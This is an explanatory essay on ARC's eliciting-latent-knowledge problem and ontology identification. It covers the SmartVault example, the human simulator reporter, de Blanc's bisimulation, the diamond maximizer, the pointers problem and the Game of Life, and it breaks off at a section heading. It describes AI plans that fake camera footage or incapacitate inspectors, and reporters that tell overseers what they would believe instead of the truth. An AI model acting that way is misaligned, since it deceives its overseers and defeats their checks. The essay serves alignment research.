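# Ontology Identification in Eliciting Latent Knowledge: Matching a Predictor's Model of the World to a Human's

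## Background: a predictor that knows more than its cameras show

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained AI model to report what it knows about the world, including facts that a human could not check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of making AI systems do what people want. The model has learned to predict something, such as what a camera will record. To predict well, it has had to learn facts that the recording leaves out. These facts are "latent" because they are stored in the model's internal state in a form that people can't read directly.

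The Alignment Research Center announced its work on eliciting latent knowledge in *ARC's first technical report*, where it described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. This is close to an older problem called ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of variables and concepts in which a person or a model represents the world. A toy example about a diamond shows why such a mapping would be useful.

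### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that guards a diamond. It has a vast array of sensors and actuators, and the right combination of them could stop even a very sophisticated robbery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators, so an AI does it. The AI's main part is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts the footage that would follow if the vault carried them out. People watch forecast footage and judge how good the outcome looks. Another model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure goes through many plans and picks one with a high score. The design is attractive because nobody needs to understand the plan, and the best plans may be far too complicated to follow.

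It is also the weakness. A plan that keeps the thief out scores well, but so does a plan that loses the diamond and leaves the camera showing a picture of it. Christiano told an earlier version of this story in *My research methodology*, where he added that a faked future can look much better than any real future available. In that case the search will select the fake.

Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install more cameras and have them watch each other, but they don't want to depend on this because it may stop working once the AI's plans become clever enough. An owner who must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is also already in a bad position. Sending a person to look only adds another sensor, and in the worst case the AI incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspector's report. If planners of this kind turn out to work very well, somebody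 will probably build them even if others decline to.

ARC's alternative is to question the predictor. Suppose it correctly forecasts that the screen will still show a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. It could hardly get this right unless something inside it tracked the tampering, and in this sense it "knows" about the tampering. If the people judging plans could get a true answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", they could reject the plan without learning how the tampering worked.

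The reporter would read the predictor's internal state and answer questions in human language. One can picture it as a second output of the same network, sharing all the computation the predictor uses to infer what is happening. ARC uses cameras as a convenient example, but poses the same problem for any model that has acquired knowledge through gradient descent. This standard training procedure adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to reduce a measure of error called the loss.

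### A Bayes net with four variables

What a reporter could do depends on what it can read inside the predictor. For their main test case, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human each reason with a different Bayes net.

A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, with no loops. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends directly on the first. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given the values of its "parents", the variables that point to it. Multiplying the matching entries from all the tables gives the probability of any complete assignment of values to the variables, as shown by the formula in the textbook chapter *Belief Networks*.

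Take four yes-or-no variables: whether a theft succeeds, whether someone tampers with the camera, whether the diamond is present, and whether a diamond appears on screen. Theft points to presence, and both presence and tampering point to the screen. Then

P(theft, tampering, present, screen) = P(theft) × P(tampering) × P(present | theft) × P(screen | present, tampering).

Christiano and colleagues give a small example with numbers. The vault has a 1% chance of stopping a robber from taking the diamond. There is also a 1% chance of tampering that makes it look as if nothing had happened. For simplicity, let the two be independent. The diamond is present exactly when the theft fails, and it appears on screen if it is present or if there is tampering. This leaves four possible states.

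| Theft succeeds | Tampering | Diamond present | Diamond on screen | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | yes | 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 |
| no | yes | yes | yes | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 |
| yes | yes | no | yes | 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 |
| yes | no | no | no | 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 |

Inference means striking out the rows that contradict an observation and rescaling the rest. Before anyone looks at the screen, the diamond has a 1% chance of being there. If the screen shows a diamond, we strike out the bottom row. The remaining rows add up to 0.0199, of which 0.0100 belongs to rows where the diamond is present, so the chance rises to 0.0100/0.0199, about 50%. If the footage also shows somebody taping a photograph over the lens, tampering is certain and we strike out the top row as well. The chance falls back to 0.0001/0.0100, which is 1%, because the screen would now show a diamond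 whether or not one was there.

A large net has too many rows to list, so a real system would have to approximate, but the principle is the same. The predictor fixes the early footage and the planned actions, infers a joint distribution over everything else, and uses that distribution to predict the later footage. If it predicts that tampering will make a diamond appear on screen, the distribution must reflect that tampering somewhere.

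Real neural networks do not work like this, at least not cleanly, as ARC acknowledges. But it argues that a predictor could plausibly use this kind of inference for some parts of the world some of the time, so a training method meant to work for every predictor should work here too. In *My research methodology*, Christiano adds that he has not seen a proposal for aligning AI that works because the model's reasoning is messy. Messiness could still delay failure. Christiano and colleagues allow that a method that works for tidy nets of up to a billion parameters might work for a messy model of up to a trillion.

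### Two reporters

ARC wants the reporter to be a direct translator, which converts the predictor's beliefs about the world into human concepts and answers from those. Suppose the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator searches the points for the diamond and sets the human's variable to match. This conversion is simple, but conversion may be very hard when there is an ontology mismatch, meaning that human concepts are missing from the predictor's model or are complicated functions of its variables.

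ARC fears a reporter called the human simulator, which works out what a human would conclude from the real and predicted footage and the planned actions. It doesn't use anything else the predictor has inferred.

The two often give the same answer. In the example of the photograph taped over the lens, a human watching the footage ends up at a 1% chance that the diamond is present, so the human simulator answers 1%. The predictor may have a much better idea than the human of when tampering is likely, and may have put the chance of tampering at 49% in advance where the human put it at 1%. This difference doesn't matter once the tampering is in plain view, so the direct translator also answers 1%.

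The human simulator and the direct translator give different answers when the human can't recognise the tampering. In the example from Christiano and colleagues, the plan includes repeatedly accessing a particular location in memory, which can corrupt neighbouring locations and eventually the camera. A human can notice the accesses but doesn't see their significance, and so leaves the chance of tampering at 1%. The predictor models the mechanism and puts the chance at 49%. The forecast footage shows the diamond sitting undisturbed. The human simulator uses the table above and answers that there is a 50% chance the diamond is there. For the direct translator, the states with a diamond on screen have a total probability of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.49 = 0.4951, and the diamond is present in only 0.01 of that, so it answers 2%.

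The human simulator's answer is as low as 50% only because the human in this example expects a robbery. If the human thought a successful theft had a 1% chance instead of a 99% chance, the same calculation would return 99.99%. If the vault relied on such a reporter, its search procedure would again be rewarded for plans that fool the people judging them.

### Training on easy questions

The obvious way to train the direct translator, which ARC takes as its baseline, is to train the reporter on questions that humans can answer confidently and hope that it keeps answering honestly when the questions get harder. A weak AI first runs the vault. Its plans are simple enough for people to follow, and if it tampers with the camera, it does so clumsily. People label what happened, and the reporter learns from the labels.

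Christiano and colleagues find this hope plausible on its face, because the predictor has to build up an understanding of the situation anyway, and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. But the labels do not require this translation. On every easy example, what a human would conclude matches what actually happened, so the direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers throughout training and incur identical loss. The loss therefore does not steer gradient descent toward either one.

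The training data give no reason to expect the direct translator, but this doesn't mean that training will produce the human simulator. The outcome depends on something else, such as which kind of function networks learn most easily, or a deliberately added penalty. ARC assumes that ordinary training practice weeds out silly reporters, such as one that answers correctly until 2022 and says "banana" from then on. The human simulator isn't silly in that way, because it follows a single consistent rule. In one sense, that rule precisely describes where the labels came from, since a human produced them by looking at footage.

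Labelling mistakes make the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces them and so scores better than the direct translator, which is penalised for answering correctly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about much the same problem before ARC did, puts more weight on this than Christiano and colleagues do. They set it aside because they think errors can be reduced, for example by penalising an answer only if a human is confident that some alternative is better, and because the two reporters would still tie even with flawless labels. That seems the right order for the theoretical work, but real training data will still contain some errors, and systematic ones favour the human simulator.

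### The rules of the game

The argument above against the baseline is one round of a game that ARC uses as its research method. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it might fail, here a predictor and a human who reason with different Bayes nets. The builder says what reporter ought to come out of training in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that could come out instead. The builder may then ask for details and try to show that the breaker's story is incoherent. The builder needs a new strategy unless this succeeds, in which case the breaker needs a new story. ARC hopes to find either a strategy that is ready for experiments because nobody can break it on paper, or a case so hard that it undermines the intuition that ELK ought to be possible.

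This is worst-case analysis, so one coherent scenario in which a strategy fails is enough to reject it. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, a commentary on the method, says that any counterexample counts, however improbable, but adds that one can also play the game with probabilistic claims. ARC uses the strict version because a method that works on AI of roughly human ability might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another. The strict version is also practical, because thinking of one way for an algorithm to fail is much quicker than finding out how it behaves in general.

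In *My research methodology*, Christiano allows stories to be improbable but requires them to be possible. He describes an AI that forecasts everything by simulating the world at the level of atoms, then notices that this can't work because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. He revises the story so that the AI reasons at a high level about some things but still uses a model that is lower-level than the human one, or merely alien to it. The original difficulty then returns.

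The standard may be too high for any strategy to meet. Christiano and colleagues report Christiano's estimate that there is perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists. Even when the breaker wins, experiments are needed to find out how often the strategy would fail with the networks people actually train. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes most of the group's 2021 approaches as alternatives it no longer pursues. More recently, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of ARC's researchers, put at the centre of the agenda methods that estimate how a network will behave from its weights, without relying on samples of its behaviour.

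A solution must also be competitive, meaning that it needs only a little more computation than training the same model without the safety method. Let M be the ordinary model and L the loss that its training minimises. The goal of ELK is a modified model M⁺ that does everything M does and can also answer a question Q in natural language. M⁺ must take about as much computation to train as M, run about as fast, and reach about the same L when nobody is asking it anything. When somebody does ask, it must not give an answer A that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another answer A′. Without the competitiveness requirement, a builder could propose spending any amount of effort on checking the labels. If honesty took that much effort, people would be tempted to do without it, and the point of the exercise is to remove that temptation.

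The other rule makes the task easier. ARC asks only for narrow elicitation, which limits ELK to questions that humans already understand and that have an unambiguous answer. Whether the original diamond is still there has a clear answer if a thief swapped it for a fake, but not if someone replaced its carbon atoms one at a time over many years, so in the second case the reporter may give any answer. The reporter also doesn't have to teach anyone new concepts. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that this limited ability would be enough for safety. They reason that if AI systems can keep people alive and well, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their wiser future selves, and that something has already gone wrong if it is debatable whether anyone is alive and well.

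The breaker has to show that a reporter gave a plainly bad answer even though the model knew better. This involves three claims. First, the model understands the question. Being able to predict what humans would say about almost any hypothetical case involving the same words is sufficient evidence of this. Second, the answer is unambiguously wrong, which usually means that it concerns something concrete, like a diamond in a room, and a central example of the thing in question. Third, the model knows that the answer is wrong. The best evidence of this is that the model correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while its reporter says the event didn't happen.

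A convincing fake on the pedestal meets all of these conditions. If a predictor forecasts a diamond on screen because its plan puts a fake there, its forecast depends on the substitution. If it can also predict how people use the words "diamond" and "still in the room", it has enough information to answer correctly. A human simulator attached to it will still answer that the diamond is safe. ARC has no formal definition of what it means for a model to know something, and has not needed one so far because the failures it has found are clear-cut.

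## What ontology identification means

Ontology identification is the problem of finding the rule that the direct translator needs to turn the predictor's variables into the human's. If the predictor's variables are X₁, …, Xₙ and the human's are H₁, …, Hₘ, the task is to find, for each Hⱼ, a function fⱼ that takes the values of some of the predictor's variables and returns the value Hⱼ should have in that situation.

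The predictor is usually unsure of the values of its own variables. After inference it has a probability P(x) for each complete assignment x, and the functions carry this uncertainty across:

P(Hⱼ = h) = the sum of P(x) over every assignment x for which fⱼ(x) = h.

The same sum works for several human variables at once, so the reporter can answer a question based on whichever ones a person would have used.

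Christiano and colleagues expect such functions to exist, though they have no general account of what makes one correct. They use "ontology identification" only for the special case of ELK in which the predictor does inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one, so that the main difficulty is working out the correspondence. They count deduction from premises in formal logic as inference. A predictor that trains further models inside itself falls outside this case and raises other difficulties.

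### Goals that outlive their ontology

The earliest write-up of the problem that ARC knows of, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), presents it as a question about an agent's goals. The agent has a utility function, a rule that scores how desirable each possible state of the world is. Its programmers define those states using an ontology they understand. If the agent later adopts a better ontology, the old rule may have nothing to apply to, which is called an "ontological crisis". For example, the agent's goal might be to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its classical physics defines by the movement of atoms. A quantum ontology may contain no clearly defined atoms, and then the agent can't score any outcome until it has translated its goal into the new ontology.

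One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal in terms of the agent's observations, which stay the same when the ontology changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because programmers care about changes in the environment, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate, as is the SmartVault's camera feed.

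The paper's alternative is a systematic way to translate between two simple models, an old one O₀ and a new one O₁. Each has a finite number of hidden states. At every step the agent acts, and the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The new state then determines the probability of each observation. T₀ᵃ is the old model's table of transition probabilities for action a, and A₀ is its table of observation probabilities. T₁ᵃ and A₁ are the corresponding tables for the new model.

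The aim is to find a map φ that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. If U is the old utility function, the translated one is U∘φ, which means that φ converts the new state into old terms and U scores the result. To choose φ, de Blanc added a second map running the other way, here called ψ, and looked for a pair that lets each model stand in for the other:

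ψT₀ᵃφ ≈ T₁ᵃ and φT₁ᵃψ ≈ T₀ᵃ for every action a.

Read from right to left, the first condition means that translating a new state into the old model, taking the action there, and translating the result back should give roughly what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict the same observations, so A₀φ should be close to A₁ and A₁ψ close to A₀. Computer scientists call this kind of mutual imitation bisimulation. The paper quantifies each mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

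In the test case, an agent believes that it stands in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the search matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one, the new second square to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It split the new middle square about evenly between the old second and third. The translated goal gives a utility of 1 to the right end and 0 to every other square, which is surely what the programmers would want.

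Other goals don't translate as neatly. If the agent had wanted to stand on the third of its four squares, the same φ would give full utility to the fourth of the five squares and about half to the middle one. This seems reasonable, though there is no right answer.

Christiano and colleagues object that bisimulation can match a faked scene with a real one. For example, in one state of the predictor's model, the diamond is gone and a rigged camera shows what the scene would look like if the diamond were safe. If the fake is good enough, this state produces the same footage, now and later, as the state in the human's model where the diamond is safe. Matching the two states then satisfies the conditions above perfectly, although the predictor's state should be matched with something like "the diamond is gone and the camera footage is fake". The method can't use the meanings of the states to rule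 out this match, because de Blanc required that it depend only on the structure of the two models, however anyone labels their states.

A clumsy fake that failed after an hour would show up as a difference in the transitions, so the objection is strongest when the tampering is most skilful, but that is the case ELK is about. The original paper did not claim to solve it. It called its method ad hoc, limited it to one class of models, and said it would take too much computation for large ones.

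### Diamonds, carbon and unknown physics

Four years later, Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, called for a wider theory of how an agent could learn about the universe it is part of and pursue complex goals there. The paper was the fifth of six that set out the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), according to MIRI's *New report* (2015).

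Soares argued that a theory of learning should not presuppose today's physics, which may turn out to be wrong or incomplete, as Newtonian physics did. Hutter's framework meets this requirement because it allows the environment to be any computer program. But it scores an agent by adding up the rewards in its observations, so it describes an agent that maximises a sensory signal, in a world that can affect it only through its senses. A goal about the world itself is hard to combine with openness to new physics, because the goal has to refer to things in the world, and a learner that is open to new physics can't have a fixed list of those things.

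The diamond maximizer, a thought experiment from Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, illustrates this difficulty. The source is an unsigned page in an online reference work on AI alignment, but Pärnpuu's 2016 philosophy thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, attributes it to Eliezer Yudkowsky. The task is to write a program that, given unlimited computing power, would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is a convenient goal because it seems easy to define precisely, as carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms.

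The programmers can still fail, either because they don't know what carbon is ultimately made of or because they know but can't find it in the agent's model of the world. The second problem is extreme for AIXI, because its hypotheses are arbitrary programs that predict its inputs. The programmers can read a program's output, which is a forecast of what the webcam will send, but the program may contain a model of the world down to the last atom in a format nobody can interpret. Arbital describes a hypothetical program that predicts well by simulating a universe, locating an advanced civilisation in it and motivating that civilisation to make the predictions. Counting diamonds would then require finding the concept of diamond in the thoughts of simulated beings.

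Suppose the programmers require every hypothesis to be in a format they can read. They know about atoms but not nuclei, so each hypothesis is a simulated universe of indivisible classical atoms. A carbon atom is an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms it bonds to. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four other type-6 objects.

This works until the agent finds evidence of nuclear and quantum physics, which none of its hypotheses describes directly. The simplest hypothesis that still fits the data is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. The agent will then choose actions that it expects to increase the amount of diamond in that imagined outer universe. It isn't obvious what those actions would be, but the agent would place no value on real diamonds.

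Intuitively, the agent should conclude that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons, and go on making diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and gives no formula for it, because nobody had proposed one. The agent would still have to decide whether carbon-14 counts, since it has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, and the old definition didn't specify. The page compares this to asking how much chimpanzees matter once we think of persons as arrangements of mental abilities. The new ontology raises cases that the old goal didn't cover, and deciding them is partly a judgement about values.

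A practical agent would change how it represents the world long before it discovered any new physics. It would represent an airplane by its wings when working on aerodynamics and by its atoms when working on chemistry, and it would replace these representations whenever it found more efficient ones. If it replaced its representation of diamonds, a hand-written utility function that counts diamonds in the old representation would have nothing to count.

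Some commenters on the page dismiss the difficulty as an artifact of the toy example. They argue that nobody should try to align a real system by writing out a model of the world and pointing to the diamonds in it, and that whatever process first taught the system the word "diamond" could keep working after its model of physics changed. That seems right about hand-written goals, but it is less reassuring for ELK, where the reporter learns the word from training on human labels, which doesn't rule out the human simulator.

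### Human concepts that may refer to nothing

The diamond maximizer problem assumes that "diamond" refers to something real. John Wentworth dropped this assumption in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), which starts from the human's model of the world. People care about trees, cars and other people, all of which they infer from raw sense data, so these are latent variables in a model of a person's mind. People care about the true values of these variables, not just their own estimates. For example, someone may want a friend who vanished ten years ago to be living happily, even though they may never find out.

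Some of these variables may not correspond to anything. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. A helpful AI can't make the ghosts happy, and merely making the person believe they are happy would miss the point. Pärnpuu gives the similar example of a system whose goal is to find the sister of someone who has no sister.

The pointers problem is to determine which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model of it, correspond to the latent variables in a given agent's model, if any do. A full solution would show when a latent variable corresponds to something and what it corresponds to. Wentworth thinks at least some do. Trees, for example, are a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree gives information about the others, so an alien with a very different model of the world could still notice the pattern. The variables for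 ghosts and perpetual motion machines probably correspond to nothing.

Without such a solution, an AI that tries to help a person must either adopt the person's model, which may predict the world poorly, or keep its own, in which the variables the person cares about may not be defined.

Asking people to judge outcomes does not solve this problem. In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows a person pictures from several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person gives a low rank to worlds where mass graves appear in the news but doesn't notice the killings in worlds where they go unreported, so the AI concludes that people prefer massacres to go unreported.

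### What ARC asks for instead

Christiano and colleagues regard the pointers problem as essentially the same as ontology identification, and they credit MIRI researchers with taking an interest in it long before them. They considered titling their report "narrow ontology identification". Their version of the problem still differs from the earlier ones in ways that determine which failures count.

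De Blanc and Yudkowsky worried about an agent whose goal must survive a change of ontology. ARC has a predictor with no goal to preserve, and wants it to answer questions. The human ontology does not change, while gradient descent produces a separate one in the predictor. ARC calls this mostly a difference of framing, but its framing gives researchers concrete things to work with, such as a set of labelled examples and a loss to which they can add penalties.

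The restriction to narrow questions is a bigger change. Earlier writers wanted a translation robust enough to judge actions that push the world into unfamiliar states, so they spent a lot of time on borderline cases. ARC would accept any answer from a reporter on a borderline case such as carbon-14.

Questions about ordinary objects can have clear answers even when the predictor's ontology is alien. Suppose a predictor represents the world as constantly changing fields, and a person asks whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago. The predictor may have no variable for a lasting object, but the answer should be yes unless somebody has secretly swapped the chair for an identical one. In that case, it would be plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it. The person's concept of a lasting object explains why the chair at 7:06 looks like the chair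 at 7:05, and the reporter has to detect when that explanation is false.

Christiano and colleagues apply the same idea to miasma, a concept almost as dubious as that of a ghost. Imagine people who think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and a predictor that models viruses. If ten guests catch flu at a party, ARC would like the reporter to say that miasma was present, because the pattern these people attribute to miasma has a real cause. If someone poisoned the guests instead, ARC would like the reporter to say that miasma was not the cause. But ARC would not reject a training strategy for getting this wrong, because the concept of miasma is too flawed to support unambiguous answers.

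So the narrow version excludes carbon-14 and most of the trouble with ghosts, but still includes the faked diamond, the case where bisimulation fails.

### Three ways for ontologies to differ

Pärnpuu argued that "ontology identification" is an umbrella term for several problems that need different treatments. Some arise when a model becomes more or less detailed, as when subatomic theory replaces atomic theory. Others arise when the level of detail stays the same but the context changes, as when a pointing finger is harmless in one culture and an insult in another. Christiano and colleagues consider how the predictor's concepts look to a human and describe three possibilities.

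The predictor's concepts may be lower-level than ours. For example, people think in terms of solid bodies and flowing liquids, plus "complicated stuff we don't quite understand", while the predictor might model the world as atoms. This textbook case is a good source of examples, but ARC doubts that it is likely. It would be easier than other cases, because scientists have experience working out how new, smaller parts make up familiar things, and they might do this more efficiently than gradient descent. ARC also expects that a suitable training penalty would make the correct translation relatively easy to pick out.

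The concepts may instead be higher-level. An AI might forecast the distant future from principles about memes and societies, without reference to what any individual wants or believes. One could still derive statements about individuals from these principles, and the AI should be good at predicting what individual people will say. The danger is that a reporter could use this skill to produce human-sounding answers without translating the AI's concepts.

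ARC worries most by far about a messy mismatch, where the predictor's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours and a person might not recognise them as concepts at all. The model might mix rules of thumb about how to think with beliefs about particular things, or reason directly from many correlations that capture real regularities but have no levels. A physicist who moves from atoms to tables at least knows what kind of explanation to look for, but a messy model may have no short explanation. It also becomes hard to tell whether the model's words express its own beliefs or only predict what a person would say.

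ARC offered only thin evidence for this in 2021. It pointed to large language models, in which researchers could recognise some structures and computations but could not interpret many others, and suggested that models might become harder to understand as they reach and pass human ability. It gave no worked example of a messy mismatch. Christiano and colleagues also say that models may well think mostly in human concepts, and that nobody knows enough to be confident either way. This is enough for worst-case analysis, but not for estimating how often the problem will come up.

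### Cells and gliders

Christiano and colleagues give a fully specified example of the first kind of mismatch, in which the predictor's concepts are lower-level than the human's. It is set in the Game of Life, a toy universe devised by the mathematician John Conway. The universe is a grid of square cells, each alive or dead and each with eight neighbours. The whole grid changes in steps according to three rules.

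- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive.
- Every other cell is dead at the next step.

Three live cells in a horizontal row, with nothing else nearby, become a column after one step. The middle cell has two live neighbours and survives. Each end cell has only one and dies. The cells just above and below the middle each have three live neighbours, so they come alive. After another step, the column becomes a row again. Another pattern, the glider, has five live cells. After four steps the same shape reappears one square across and one square down, so it travels diagonally over the grid.

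The predictor in the example has learned these rules, and its variables are the cells. It infers a probability for each possible history of the grid that fits the observations so far. The people in this universe observe only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells.

They infer objects from these totals. When a glider crosses from one block into the next, the first total drops by five and the second rises by five. After seeing this pattern repeatedly, they conclude that an object is moving between blocks, and they call it a D. They can write all of their physics in a small table.

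| Object | Size | Behaviour | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | varies | grows and shrinks at random | two objects collide |
| Stable | varies | stays still | Active turns into it on 10% of steps |
| A | 4 | stays still | Active decays into it on 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | moves back and forth | Active decays into it on 3% of steps |
| C | 6–8 | flickers between sizes | Active decays into it on 1% of steps |
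| D | 5 | moves diagonally | Active emits it on 2% of steps |
| E | 13 | moves along a row or column | Active emits it on 0.1% of steps |

"Active" and "Stable" are catch-all terms for patterns that confuse people. The rotating row of three cells fits the entry for B, although nobody in this universe knows that a B is related to rows. The table gives probabilities even though the real rules are deterministic, because people describe the cells' exact behavior only coarsely. People reason much as the predictor does, but over histories of objects, and they assign a low probability to any history in which objects depart from their usual behavior.

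Now put the same question to both reporters: what is the probability that a given place contains a D at a given time? The direct translator has a dictionary that lists the cell pattern for each object, and under D it has the five cells of a glider. It looks through the histories that the predictor still considers possible and adds up the probabilities of those with that pattern in that place at that time:

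direct translator's answer = the sum of P(history) over the histories with a glider there.

This is the formula from the start of the section, with a function that returns "yes" if the five cells are in place and "no" if they aren't. The human simulator has no use for the cell patterns. For each history it works out the block totals that people would observe, calculates what people would infer from those totals, and averages the results:

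human simulator's answer = the sum of P(history) × P(people infer a D there, given the totals in that history).

If a single glider crosses an otherwise empty region, both answers are close to 100%. They can differ if the region contains debris. Suppose the predictor assigns 30% probability to histories with a glider in the right place and 70% to histories in which the glider hits some debris and breaks up, but five live cells from the wreckage happen to enter the next block at the right moment. The totals are the same in every case, and people who see them would be 95% sure of a D. The direct translator's answer is then 30%, while the human simulator's is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 95% = 95%.

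The example's designers know exactly which cells make up each object, so it is clear which reporter is right. Christiano and colleagues chose the example for that reason, since they can say what the direct translator should do here without a general theory of correct mappings. However, the dictionary must list every cell of every object, so it grows with the size of the objects, and this affects which reporter is easier to learn.

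People in such a universe could have a good concept without knowing what it corresponds to. In a later ARC example, *Finding gliders in the game of life*, scientists have only two sensors, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If they fired independently, the second would fire exactly 100 steps after the first on 0.0001% of steps, but the scientists see this happen a hundred times as often. They suppose that something travels from the first sensor to the second and call it a glider, without knowing that it consists of five live cells.

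The word still has a meaning that the sensor readings alone can't settle. Suppose one glider passes the first sensor but never reaches the second, and a different glider reaches the second sensor exactly 100 steps later. ARC doesn't count this as a glider travelling between the sensors, but the readings are the same as if one had, so the human simulator would report a glider.

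## Why better labels lead back to the mapping problem

Training on easy questions fails because the labels record only what people conclude from footage, and the human simulator reproduces those conclusions. An obvious remedy is to get labels from people who know more than the footage shows. Christiano and colleagues consider three increasingly ambitious ways to do this, and the counterexample to the most ambitious is an ontology mismatch.

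Written out in full, the argument that ontology identification is the core obstacle in ELK has five premises:

1. A reporter can fit any set of human labels by reasoning as well as possible within the labellers' own model of the world. If the predictor knows something that this model leaves out, the reporter can give wrong answers about it without ever having lost points in training.
2. People can't always extend their model to cover what the predictor knows, at least not at a competitive cost.
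3. If people instead adopt whatever model predicts best, it may have no variable for the things they have to label.
4. To label anything with such a model, people must first work out how their concepts correspond to its variables, which is ontology identification.
5. The other difficulties in ELK are smaller than this one, or nobody can make headway on them until somebody solves it.

Premises 1 to 4 imply that ontology identification remains an obstacle even with better labels, and premise 5 implies that it is the core obstacle. Because ARC studies the worst case, it needs the first four premises to hold only in some coherent scenario. A forecast about real systems would also need evidence that their concepts will be unlike ours.

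### Asking the person who planned the trick

The builder's first idea is to let a trusted person operate the SmartVault by hand and try to fool observers. The operator then labels what happened. Because the operator chose each action for its effect, they know about tampering that an equally clever observer would miss.

Suppose a person could think of a hundred software vulnerabilities in the camera. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. An observer who studies the footage and the actions thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the label wrong, while the direct translator gets it right. If observers check three of the hundred at random, a reporter that copies them will miss 97% of such plans, so training should eliminate it.

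The breaker responds by proposing a more capable bad reporter. The operator used a human model of the world to make the plan, so an observer could follow it once somebody explained it. A reporter could therefore simulate a very patient observer who checks all hundred vulnerabilities. This won't work perfectly in every case. For example, an operator could encrypt a message that an identical observer would need exponential time to recover. But the reporter can still do the best possible inference within the human Bayes net, and ARC argues that this is enough. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the footage will look normal, it must have detected the vulnerability, so the reporter can detect it too. If the predictor fails to detect it, the direct translator also gets the label wrong. In both cases, the direct translator does no better than this reporter on the training set.

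The bad reporter fails later, when the vault's AI finds an attack that no human could have planned. The attack might exploit a fact about transistors that people don't know. Even careful thought within the human model would not reveal the attack, so the reporter answers that all is well.

This supports premise 1 well, but leaves one gap. The reporter has to find the trick by searching through everything a human might have thought of, while the direct translator can look it up in work the predictor has already done. If the search takes enough computation, a penalty on computation could favour the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues discuss this possibility when they turn from labels to regularizers (penalties added to the training loss).

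### Helping people to catch up

If people don't know enough about transistors, they could learn. ARC uses "doing science" to mean anything people do to improve their model of the world, from reading books to running experiments. People working alone would fall behind a system that learns extremely quickly, so the builder gives them AI assistants.

The assistants might be untrustworthy. Several proposals try to prevent this, including debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling. Roughly, they train AI systems only on tasks that can be split repeatedly into subtasks until a person can check the smallest ones directly. ARC has many doubts about these proposals but assumes for the sake of argument that they work. An operator with such assistants could plan attacks using the new transistor physics and label them correctly. A reporter that reasons within the old human model would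 then fail in training.

The breaker replies that there is no particular reason science should acquire the same knowledge as gradient descent for the same amount of computation. Gradient descent produced the predictor's model because it fits the data, whether or not anyone could understand it, while science adds only what people can understand. ARC's example is AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a stronger AlphaFold might take much less computation than training a model that can explain why a given protein folds as it does. If teaching people what the predictor knows takes many times as much computation as training the predictor, the method isn't competitive. With a competitive amount of computation, people end up with a better model that still has gaps, and a reporter that reasons within that improved model can fit all their labels.

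ARC admits that this is only plausible on its face. A builder could win the round by proving that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can, and ARC has no proof that they can't. ARC's current research depends on optimism about a similar question. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) bets that explaining a neural network's behaviour is not much harder than finding that behaviour by gradient descent, partly because people doing mathematics have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and reliably explained them the same way. He puts the odds at less than even.

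Winning that bet would not refute premise 2. Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, says in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that ARC's explanations would be in a mathematical language that software could use but people could not follow. These explanations might help to catch a faked diamond automatically, but they would not teach a labeller anything about transistors.

### Adopting the model that predicts best

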